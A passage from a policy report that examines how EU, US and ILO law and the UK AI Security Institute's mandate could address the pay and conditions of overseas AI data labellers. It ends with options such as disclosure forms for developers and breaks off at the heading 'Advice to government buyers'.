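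In February 2026 the EU greatly reduced the number of companies that must comply. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), an EU company previously had to have more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million, but now it needs more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The French developer would have met the old thresholds but does not meet the new ones. For foreign companies, only turnover within the EU counts, and the threshold is also €1.5 billion. The American developer is well above that, so the law would apply to it but not to its French competitor.

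National authorities will enforce the directive and will be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, the cap reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). The amendment also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so a Kenyan worker who wants compensation from the developer will depend on national law.

None of this applies yet. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law and name their authorities, and companies must comply a year later, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. Developers may well have automated much of today's labelling by then.

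The UN Guiding Principles, which helped to shape the directive, are a good guide to what the American developer should do if it finds a problem. If the developer pays the contractor too little to cover the legal minimum wage, it contributes to the underpayment and should stop doing so. If the contractor took the passports without any pressure from the developer, the harm is only "directly linked" to the developer's services, but the developer should still use whatever influence it has over the contractor. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract, after assessing whether the workers would lose their jobs, as many at Sama did when Meta left.

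The principles also allow a company with many suppliers to begin where the risk of harm is greatest. For a company that only makes chatbots, data work should be one of the first priorities. A company that also makes phones might reasonably start with the mines and factories in its supply chain and take years to reach its data labellers.

### Two bans on forced-labour products

A 2024 EU regulation will ban the sale and export of products made with forced labour. It applies to sellers of any size, so the French developer would not be exempt for being small. The European Commission will lead investigations into suspected forced labour outside the EU. A product found to break the rules must come off the market.

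But the regulation covers products, which it defines as items that can be valued in money and traded. The contractor sells the developers a service, and customers who pay for a chatbot on a developer's servers also buy a service. A downloadable model is harder to classify. Someone could argue that it is a product, because in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice used a very similar definition when it decided that software supplied over the internet with a permanent licence could count as "goods" under a different EU law. Someone could also argue that smart glasses are made with forced labour if their software depends on images that people were forced to label. Nobody has yet tested either argument, and both would need evidence of forced labour, not just low pay.

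The American ban is older and even more closely tied to physical goods. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports of "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" made with forced labour. Customs officers can stop a shipment on reasonable suspicion, before anyone has proved the abuse in court, but labelled data does not arrive at a port.

A 2015 court case suggests that the Tariff Act's forced-labour section would not cover data, even if someone asked customs to act. An American company sent scans of patients' teeth to Pakistan, where staff turned them into digital models for making dental aligners and sent the files back. A federal appeals court decided that the word "articles" in the Act's section on unfair imports meant only material things, so that section did not apply to the files. Labelled images follow almost the same route, from the client to a foreign office and back. The forced-labour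 section also uses the word "articles", though the judges were not interpreting that section.

Forced-labour victims can also sue in American courts under a trafficking law that is not limited to goods. It applies to anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that used forced labour. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of such a claim against Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies over Congolese cobalt, because buying from a supply chain did not amount to taking part in a venture with the supplier. A court might treat an AI developer differently if it chose the images, wrote the instructions and supplied the software, because it would be more closely involved than a company buying cobalt through several traders.

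Pressure from the United States may lead other countries to ban imports made with forced labour. Travers Smith links a recent "flurry of bills" in various countries to an American threat of tariffs on governments that do too little about such imports. Unless lawmakers include services, the new bans will cover only goods, as existing ones do.

### The new treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency where governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The treaty, Convention 193, passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the United States voted against it, Australia voted for it and Britain abstained.

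The convention covers online work, and Human Rights Watch names data labelling and content moderation. It also covers self-employed workers, which matters because many labelling platforms treat their workers as independent contractors. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) examines what these workers would gain. De Stefano advised the Workers' Group during the negotiations, so he has some reason to read the text generously.

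Platforms would have to tell workers how they calculate pay and deductions, and how they use automated systems to manage work. If such a system closed a worker's account, the worker could ask for a written explanation and a review involving a human. This would help a labeller whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. It might not have helped the African workers who lost their Remotasks accounts in 2024, since managers probably made that decision themselves.

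Employees would be entitled to at least the local minimum wage, but governments would only have to consider extending this to the self-employed. Workers could also withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. De Stefano thinks this could protect someone who has to view harmful content. The right may be hard to apply to trauma that builds up over months, because no single image may seem dangerous enough.

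The convention less clearly covers the labellers in the example above. Under its definition, a platform uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate work at a customer's request. A contractor with an office, supervisors and its own employees may not fit that definition, even if its employees all work on computers. It could count as an intermediary if it supplied workers to a platform, but in the example it deals directly with the developers. Kenyan employment law already protects its staff, so the convention would mainly help people who work from home through an online account.

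The convention binds only countries that ratify it, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. It will come into force 12 months after two countries have done so, The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026) reports. No country is known to have ratified it, and if none has, it cannot come into force before December 2027. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister in September to ask for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers* considers ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely in Europe.

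A country that ratifies the convention must apply it to platforms that operate in its territory and to platform workers based there. Kenya would therefore have to protect home-based labellers in Nairobi, but it might struggle to enforce the rules against an American platform with no Kenyan office. Under the convention, the law of the country where the labellers work should "preferably" govern their terms of work, which would make it harder for a platform to insist on Californian law. The ILO has no power to enforce the convention, as the Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin notes, but its members can file complaints that may lead to investigations.

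In 2025 Labour 20, the G20's trade union group, called on governments to introduce compulsory due diligence and public oversight for all digital labour platforms operating within their borders, according to the Mail & Guardian's *AI must serve labour, not subjugate it, G20 labour group says* (2025). One of the South African union leaders involved also wanted a binding ILO convention, and the ILO adopted one within a year. But the convention mainly regulates platforms and intermediaries, and does not require the AI developers who order the work to check how their suppliers treat people. Unions can repeat their call when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, though Britain left a due diligence duty out of its own bill and abstained on the convention.

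### What must developers disclose under the EU AI Act?

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The EU's AI Office has issued a template for the summary, which covers public datasets, licensed material, websites, users' data and data generated by other AI models. The summary helps a newspaper find out whether a developer may have used its articles, but it does not include where the labellers worked or what they earned.

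The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for the more detailed documents that developers keep for the AI Office. Developers fill it in to describe their methods and resources for annotating data. "Resources" could include people, so a developer might mention that it hired 300 labellers through a contractor in Nairobi. But it could instead describe its software, and the form has no questions about pay, working hours or counselling.

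The Act mentions labelling more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Developers of these systems must manage how they annotate, label and clean their data. The rule is about data quality and bias, so an official could ask whether the labellers had made too many mistakes. If they made mistakes because they had to label 250 passages in a shift, the official might learn about their working conditions, but the Act would only require the developer to correct the data.

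### Who could act on a complaint today?

A labeller who earns less than Kenya's legal minimum can already go to the country's labour inspectors and courts, which can examine payslips and order the contractor to pay, whichever developer it works for. Judging by the moderators' claims against Meta, workers may also be able to bring claims against a foreign client, but a case can take years.

Outside Kenya, she could complain to a national contact point, an office that hears complaints under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies. The United States, Britain and France each have one. These offices can offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order a company to pay anyone, and the company can refuse to take part.

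No authority can currently act on the developer's part in the problem, such as paying a price too low to cover legal wages. From July 2029 a union in Nairobi could send evidence about the American developer to an EU authority, which could investigate and fine the developer, but that authority could do nothing about the French developer. In Britain, even under the new bill, the Home Office could act only on the quality of the British developer's statement.

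No public body has the task of routinely asking AI developers who labelled their data and on what terms. Kenyan inspectors can ask a contractor in Kenya, but they have no authority over its competitors in Ghana or the Philippines. The EU's AI Office has no legal duty to look into wages. The EU's due diligence authorities will have a reason to ask about wages, but only at the largest companies, and they may know little about how developers build AI.

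## Should a safety institute keep to national security?

A safety institute has good reason to spend most of its time on national security, because few other public bodies can do that work. The case for this focus is weaker when it assumes that other parts of government will deal with everything else. Britain's institute stopped working on bias in February 2025, and the research scheme that ministers named as a replacement ended within five weeks.

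### Scarce staff and secret knowledge

Some tests need a rare combination of skills and access. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, an institute needs a chemist with security clearance, a programmer who can get the model to perform at its best, and access to the model before its release. If the British institute asks some of its hundred or so technical staff to study recruitment software or payslips, it will have fewer people to test models for nerve agent risks.

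Narayan, the AI minister, used part of this argument in February 2026, when MPs and peers asked him why the institute had changed its name. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records his answer that AI had growing implications for national security. He was also sure that the name had affected the institute's ability to attract "particular types of talent", and pointed out that its new leaders had experience of national security assessments. Narayan was not yet a minister when Kyle renamed the institute, and he said his account was second-hand.

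Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more than test unreleased models, but they share the worry about staff. They call the technical staff its most critical asset, and say the institute should not become a research funder or lead the introduction of AI in public services.

The shortage is a reason to choose tasks carefully, but it doesn't rule out testing for bias in particular. Early access to models is as scarce as clearance, and just as useful for finding bias as for finding hacking skills. Some tests for bias are also simple. The company Coefficient Systems used a small government grant to create eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for the names. It then asked several language models to rank the candidates, 200 times for each job. One model tended to favour women for a job in human resources and men for a senior software job, according to *The Fairness Innovation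 Challenge* (2025), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's staff could run the same test on an unreleased model, which an outside firm would not normally see.

Safety institutes already do some work beyond national security. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

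The argument for keeping to national security is much stronger when applied to labour conditions, because early access to a model does not help an institute assess them. An institute could hire labour inspectors instead of reassigning chemists, but ministers might reasonably ask why those inspectors should work at a safety institute.

### What happened to the work on bias?

A narrow mandate makes sense if somebody else deals with the other harms. Britain has an equality regulator, a data protection regulator and labour inspectors, all with legal powers that the institute lacks. They know the law on discrimination and unpaid wages better than people who test models do. But they have their own priorities, and may not deal with the harms that the institute stops covering.

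Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, raised this problem when Kyle announced the new name. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he was "deeply concerned" that bias was no longer in the institute's scope, and thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days later Kyle said the department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. What happened to those two efforts is the best available test of whether other parts of government take on tasks that an institute drops.

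The Challenge was a grant scheme the department launched in 2023. It gave four projects a little over £465,000 in total, less than 1% of what the institute now receives in a year. It ended in March 2025, so it was almost over when Kyle cited it.

The results were a reason to continue. DSIT reported in December 2025 that all four projects had found bias. The Open University found differences by gender and disability in software that predicts student performance. A team at King's College London found that a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients worked less well for people with short medical records, and that its training data included too few women. The Alan Turing Institute's result is less clear. It tested a model that judges the mood of financial texts and found no significant gap between texts about the Global South and the Global North, although the model performed inconsistently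 on real news.

Ministers kept citing the Challenge after it had closed, as three answers published by Parallel Parliament show. In July 2025 a minister told an MP who had asked about gender bias that the department had "recently concluded" it. In November another MP asked whether developers should have to disclose bias in their systems. Narayan mentioned the Challenge in the past tense and then the institute's tests for risks to national security, which by then left out bias. He cited the Challenge again on 24 December. Ministers did not name a successor in any of the three answers.

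The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced on 22 January, a month before Kyle's letter, that the department was dividing the unit's work among other teams. The unit had existed since 2018, at first as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and had about 33 full-time staff in 2024. Its work on AI assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The government later set up an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems, so assurance as a whole did not shrink. But assurance covers much more than bias, and nothing published shows how much of the money went to fairness.

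It is hard even to establish who took over the rest. On 20 October 2025 the digital minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament in *Innovation* (Murray, 2025) that the unit's work for the public sector had joined the Government Digital Service. A day later, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), he answered an MP who had asked how many people now did this work. He gave no number and said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the digital service.

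The break-up of the department in July 2026 scattered this work further. Dunlop explains in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the digital service went to the culture department, away from AI policy. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs complained that they still did not know where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

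| Work | Responsible body in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for research on fairness | Science department | Ended in March 2025, with no successor named |
| Responsible use of AI in the public sector | Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Government Digital Service, now in the culture department |
| AI assurance | Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | AI Opportunities Unit; its department after July 2026 is unclear |
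| Tests of frontier models for bias | AI Safety Institute, under its 2023 plans | No body named |

The regulators remain, and ministers rely on them heavily. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. But Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut. She also describes a case that no frontier test would have caught in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The tax authority had tried to identify people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but 63% of those it identified had not left for good. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and the records did not show it.

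That case supports part of the government's argument, because a regulator that knows the benefits system is better placed to find such an error than someone who tests chatbots for hacking skills. But a regulator needs money to look for such errors. None of the three regulators at the hearing could refuse approval to a new AI product. When Narayan appeared before the same committee three weeks later, he had not seen a single review of gaps in AI regulation across government, and he said each department was responsible for its own ethics.

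The government still works on bias, through regulators who enforce equality law and officials who write guidance. But ministers ended the research scheme, dispersed the specialists, and have not named anyone to test frontier models for bias before release. The practical loss may be small, because the main results the institute published in May 2024 did not cover bias either. Even so, Kyle's assurance that his department was dealing with bias proved unreliable.

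Data workers abroad have even less to rely on than British job applicants, who can turn to an underfunded equality regulator. No British regulator covers a labeller in Nairobi, for example.

### Would a wider mandate cost an institute its access?

The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, so it has to avoid driving companies away. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament, describes the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers. A company may welcome help in finding out whether its model can design a weapon, but it has much less to gain from questions about what its contractors pay their workers. If the institute asked such questions, the company might hand over its next model late or not at all.

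However, a narrow mandate has not guaranteed access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reports that in May 2024, when the safety institute still had bias on its list, three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access it had requested. In autumn 2026, after more than a year and a half of focusing on security, the safety institute lost access to new American models for 17 days because of a request from the White House. Nobody has reported that bias or labour played a part in either episode. Commercial caution seems a likelier explanation for the first, and American policy explains the second.

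Fear of losing access can also keep an institute quiet about much more than wages. A company that dislikes questions about labellers will also dislike a report that its model helps hackers. If officials avoid asking about labellers to protect the relationship, they have the same reason to soften their findings on hacking, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Many people who test AI told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. For example, companies prioritised safety problems that might damage their reputation over those with larger effects on society.

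The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed giving the safety institute legal powers. Companies would have to provide their models, training data and documents, and officials could block a release that seemed too unsafe. Regulators on this scale typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the industry might have to pay fees. In February 2026 Narayan saw no need to change the safety institute's design, because its access was "unparalleled globally". He promised to keep the question under review, and the White House made its request seven months later.

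A law would have limits too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which listed compulsory access among the gaps in British law, points out that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling to its nearly 70 million people, but a company might respond by launching later there. And if Washington asked a company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would have to refuse one of the two governments. Legal powers would still make the institute less dependent on companies' willingness to cooperate, and officials need that independence to ask them awkward questions about pay.

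### What do voters expect for their money?

Unlike foreign data workers, British people fund the institute through their taxes and can vote out the government that runs it. Whatever a state owes those workers in principle, a minister has to explain each year's spending to people at home, and protection from attack is easy to explain. "Our first responsibility is to keep our country safe," Narayan said in October 2026.

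Surveys allow a partial check of Kyle's claim that the narrower task matched public expectations. In November 2024, three months before he renamed the institute, the research organisation NatCen surveyed 3,513 British adults for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. It drew them from a randomly sampled panel (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*), so the results should be more reliable than those of a poll that anyone can join. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. NatCen found this view across the political spectrum.

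Nearly nine in ten respondents also thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of AI products that posed a risk of serious harm, and more than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee safety (Computer Weekly, *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*). In further polling, published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*).

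These results neither confirm nor refute Kyle's claim. Someone could want strict laws on AI and also want the institute to work only on weapons and hacking. The reported findings do not show how people would divide the institute's time between security and bias, and none of them concerns workers abroad. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing that more regulation would be reassuring, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published the results, campaigns for more regulation.

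The surveys do show that most people wanted someone to have the power to stop dangerous products, and Kyle's changes did not provide that. Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised binding regulation of the companies behind the most powerful models, as Parker (2025) recalls in *Great (public) expectations*. People who had heard of the institute may have remembered that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones.

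A focus on security also makes it harder for voters to hold an institute to account, because they cannot judge a classified test and may not learn that it took place. "Security" can then come to mean the interests of the state, or of whoever runs it, even when these differ from the safety of the public. The American centre, for example, has been instructed to resist foreign regulation, which may help American companies but does little to protect people from cyberattacks.

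Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, raised a related concern about Britain in February 2025. The British institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory while AI companies were bringing their models into military use. Attackers might exploit weaknesses in those models or extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She thought the work needed evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

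Her concern matters even to someone who cares only about British lives. A defence ministry that wants a system quickly may prefer a tester who finds few faults, and secrecy would make it harder for Parliament to learn that the tester had missed some. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Britain.

### Does security work already protect people abroad?

If British testers find that a model gives useful advice on spreading a virus, and its developer corrects the fault, people are safer in Lagos as well as in Leeds. Supporters of a security mandate can argue that foreigners get this protection without paying for it. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks. Narayan assured the human rights committee that British work on AI safety was "very much conscious" of effects on people in other countries.

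This argument works well for dangers that are the same everywhere, but it is less convincing when the danger depends on language or on how people use a system. A British team that tested only in English would have missed the weak safeguards in Kiswahili that the Network found in its multilingual exercise. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued more broadly in 2024 that engineers can test a car engine with a fair idea of how people will use it, but a test of a general-purpose model reveals little about the safety of the products companies build on it. The same chatbot might help with homework in one country and replace a doctor in another. The institute also found existing tests particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities, and a test that overlooks minorities in Britain is unlikely to pick up effects on people abroad.

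The benefits also depend on what the institute shares and with whom. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle promised to share its research with "our allies". He did not list them, but they are unlikely to include every country where people use the same models.

Other governments may also have different concerns. Narayan returned from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 pleased that the discussion had moved from distant dangers to harms people were already experiencing, such as risks to children and violence against women. He contrasted the roughly 250 people at Bletchley with 250,000 in India and called the earlier discussion "a very insular, elite conversation". A year earlier, his own government had removed bias, an everyday harm, from the institute's remit.

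Security work may even make matters worse for data workers. The labellers in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse and torture because OpenAI was building a safety filter. If testers persuade a developer to block more kinds of dangerous material, someone may have to read and label more of it. Blocking it would make the model safer for users in any country, but the labellers might need more counselling.

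### Harms at home and workers abroad

Critics of the institute often mention workers, but most of them are talking about people whose employers use AI, or about the public in Britain, rather than the people who label data abroad.

The best-known early protest was an open letter to Sunak at the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International and the main American union federation. They complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI", according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*. The institute did not yet exist, so they were objecting to the summit's narrow guest list. As examples of what was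 at stake, Kate Bell of the TUC cited how people work, how companies hire them and who gets fired.

Another TUC official, Mary Towers, came closer to including data workers. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering before the summit, she wanted workers to have a voice "at each stage of the AI value chain". Taken literally, that includes data labelling. But the committees she proposed would let employees influence only how their own employer buys, develops and uses AI. They would not help someone who works for a contractor in another country.

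Birtwistle's criticism in 2025 also concerned harm from finished systems. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. His demands could all be met without changing labellers' pay. Khlaaf's statement was about military use and did not mention labour.

By autumn 2026 the debate had turned to regulation and access. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the Westminster magazine The House, Taylor (2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but sees it on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to support British testing firms and to study neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to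 neither of the two AI superpowers. That could be useful to smaller countries, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose no work on data workers' conditions.

The clearest exception is the Ada Lovelace Institute's article of May 2024, which said that companies should have to tell the safety institute and regulators about, among other things, their models' energy and water use and the "labour practices" in their supply chains. The article did not explain who would check these reports, or what an official should do on learning that a contractor paid its labellers less than the legal minimum.

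## How could a safety institute act on harm to workers abroad?

A safety institute could ask developers to disclose who did their data work and on what terms, and check the answers against what its staff know about training models. Few other public bodies could do that. The institute is much less suited to inspecting offices in Nairobi, where Kenyan labour inspectors already have legal authority and would probably cost less. Someone has to explain why harm to a labeller is a matter of AI safety before a minister gives an institute any of this work.

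### Safety as a matter of labour

In an article for International Workers' Day 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance treats the production of data as labour and compares data workers with the Melbourne stonemasons who won an eight-hour day in 1856. The Center considers data workers' conditions a matter of safety and health as well as pay, because the work affects their minds and bodies. It wants workers in Africa, Asia and Latin America to be at the centre of the campaign for better conditions.

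The article also questions whether a standard working day suits everyone, since such a schedule doesn't account for seasonal work or caring for relatives. An institute that wrote rules for labellers without consulting them could easily regulate the wrong thing.

Rachel Coldicutt's firm, Careful Industries, organised the April workshop in Nairobi with the Center. In *"I've got an idea!" On pluralism and resisting deskilling*, Coldicutt (2026) sees a strong argument that technology made by exploiting people is not safe and needs "appropriate mitigations". Her team had already reviewed 333 sources on AI safety. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) concludes that organisations buying AI often know too little about its supply chain to assess the risks. It suggests that suppliers could provide data on working conditions in labelling and hardware production.

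The Center's use of "safety" is normal in other industries, where it covers injuries to staff as well as customers. But an agency that crash-tests cars doesn't usually inspect the factories that make them. The Center's argument is a reason for a government to protect data workers, but it doesn't show which public body should do it.

Other governments may also want a say in defining safety. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, disputes the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is.

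### Do bad conditions make AI less safe?

If poor working conditions make AI models less safe, even an institute with a narrow mandate has a reason to look at them. Tired or frightened workers might mislabel dangerous material, a filter trained on those labels would repeat the errors, and the finished model would let more of the material through. Most of the research tests only the first step, whether working conditions affect the labels.

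Clear instructions seem to improve data workers' accuracy more than bonus pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) ran an experiment with 307 people who labelled images. Some received clear rules, some incomplete rules, and some only a vague standard. Everyone was paid £4.50, and some people in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy. Clear rules improved accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, while the bonus improved it by 3%. People with both clear rules and the bonus got about 87% of the labels right, but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group.

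*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) analysed 14,040 medical images labelled by 156 professional annotators and 708 workers from an online platform. Adding example pictures to the instructions improved the labels, but adding text alone did not. The professionals consistently did better than the platform workers, though this may reflect their training more than their terms of employment.

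Studies disagree on whether higher pay improves the quality of work. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), researchers randomly assigned 800 online workers to four pay schemes and asked them to spot differences between pictures. Workers with higher basic pay gave more correct answers. Among the studies listed in *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), one found that higher pay improved quality, another that quality rose and then fell as pay increased, and several that pay affected only speed. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material.

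Time pressure probably does some damage to the quality of labels. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that a flat fee per item leaves slow, careful workers with a very low hourly wage and so encourages haste. Yet in *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of 674 American platform workers labelling videos, people who took longer were only slightly more accurate. Time had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of the right labels that a worker found (recall), so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. It had almost no correlation with the share of a worker's labels that were right (precision). These people chose their own pace, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has to label 250 violent passages in a shift.

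A newer argument concerns the ratings developers use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. Raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the second model. Random mistakes mostly cancel out across many raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that mistakes caused by stress might not, because stress could push many raters in the same direction.

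They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 20% of the choices come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. Overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), say from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. The second model gives the answer a score advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds more than triple.

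Shared conditions also make it harder to measure such a shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under strain prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional sympathy. A chatbot trained on those raters' choices might comfort a suicidal user for too long before suggesting where to get help. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this has happened. Most reports of strain come from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody outside the companies knows how often the people who do that work also rate chatbot answers.

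An institute could help test their prediction that raters' preference for such answers grows as they see more distressing material. Only the companies have the individual records needed for this test. The AI Security Institute already studies how models influence people, so requesting these records would fit its current work.

The studies support a link between clear instructions and accurate labels and, less consistently, between pay and accuracy. They make it plausible that bad working conditions lead to less safe AI, but none traces the bad treatment of a group of workers to a more dangerous model.

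If the link turned out to be false, data workers would still be entitled to their legal wages and to protection from foreseeable harm. The man who says his employer showed him sexual images without warning would have the same complaint if he had labelled every image correctly. Relying on the technical argument is also risky for workers, because a developer could satisfy it by adding pictures to the instructions or replacing the labellers with software.

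### Five options

The table lists what an institute could do, from the least demanding option to the most.

| Option | New legal power needed | Skills | Who might do it better | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair terms for the institute's own raters | None | Contracts, staff welfare | Nobody | Pass the work to an online platform |
| Disclosure form for developers | None if voluntary, a law if compulsory | Model training, labour statistics | EU AI Office, for models sold in the EU | Give averages, leave out subcontractors |
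| Advice to government buyers | None for advice, purchasing rules for a binding test | Public purchasing, wage data | Central purchasing body | Supply good paperwork, sell through another firm |
| Network project with supplying countries | None, but contractors must agree to take part | Experiments, psychology, local languages | International Labour Organization | Offer only the best-run office |
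| Inspection of contractors | Consent of the host country | Labour inspection, accounting, interviewing | Host country's labour inspectors | Coach staff, falsify records, move the work |

To protect its own raters, an institute would first list everyone who writes or translates text, rates model output or tests models by attacking them on its behalf, including people employed by its contractors and grant holders. It would then write minimum terms into each contract: a local living wage, payment for training and waiting time, a daily limit on disturbing material, the right to skip an item, and counselling. Someone outside the project should ask the raters anonymously whether these terms were met and compare their answers with payment records.

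If 200 raters each worked 50 hours a year and the institute paid them £5 an hour more than before, the extra cost would be £50,000, less than 0.1% of the British institute's budget. This would help very few people, but officials would learn what decent terms cost before asking companies to provide them, and companies could not accuse them of ignoring their own advice.

**A standard form** should cover each contractor and subcontractor, the countries where people worked, their number and employment status, their pay, their daily targets, the disturbing material they saw, and the support they received. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses how researchers report on annotators, and its coding scheme has useful categories for the form. It separates a specific pay rate from a "general mention" of payment, and country of origin from country of residence.

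That distinction would expose many vague answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper for a public dataset of human ratings, names the two firms that managed the raters, which is more than many developers disclose. But it gives no hourly pay figure for either firm. It says only that Scale AI follows various standards to provide "fair and competitive pay" that depends on the project, skills and local living costs, and that Translated paid active annotators at least the local minimum wage.

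An average wage can also hide low pay. If a contractor pays 90 labellers $1.40 an hour and ten specialists $40, the average is $5.26, almost four times what the labellers earn. The form should therefore require the lowest and median wages, calculated over all hours worked.

An institute could introduce the form through public consultation, as the US agency NIST does with its technical guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. After a similar consultation that included data workers' associations, the institute would ask developers for a completed form with each new frontier model and publish the answers, including which questions were left blank. Some developers already have part of the information. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that some teams have written guidelines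 on annotators' pay and conditions, and that several have tried new pay structures or provided mental health resources.

The institute's engineers would be most useful in checking developers' answers. Suppose a developer's technical documents mention a million labelled passages, but the developer reports 2,000 nine-hour shifts on its form. That means 500 passages per shift, twice the highest figure in the documents about OpenAI's work with Sama. Either the targets were brutal, software did some of the labelling, or the developer left out a subcontractor. A labour ministry might not notice the discrepancy because its staff would have no reason to read the technical documents.

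Some developers would refuse to complete a voluntary form. Publishing the names of developers that complete it would put some pressure on the rest. If few responded, Parliament would have to make the form compulsory.

### Advice to government buyers

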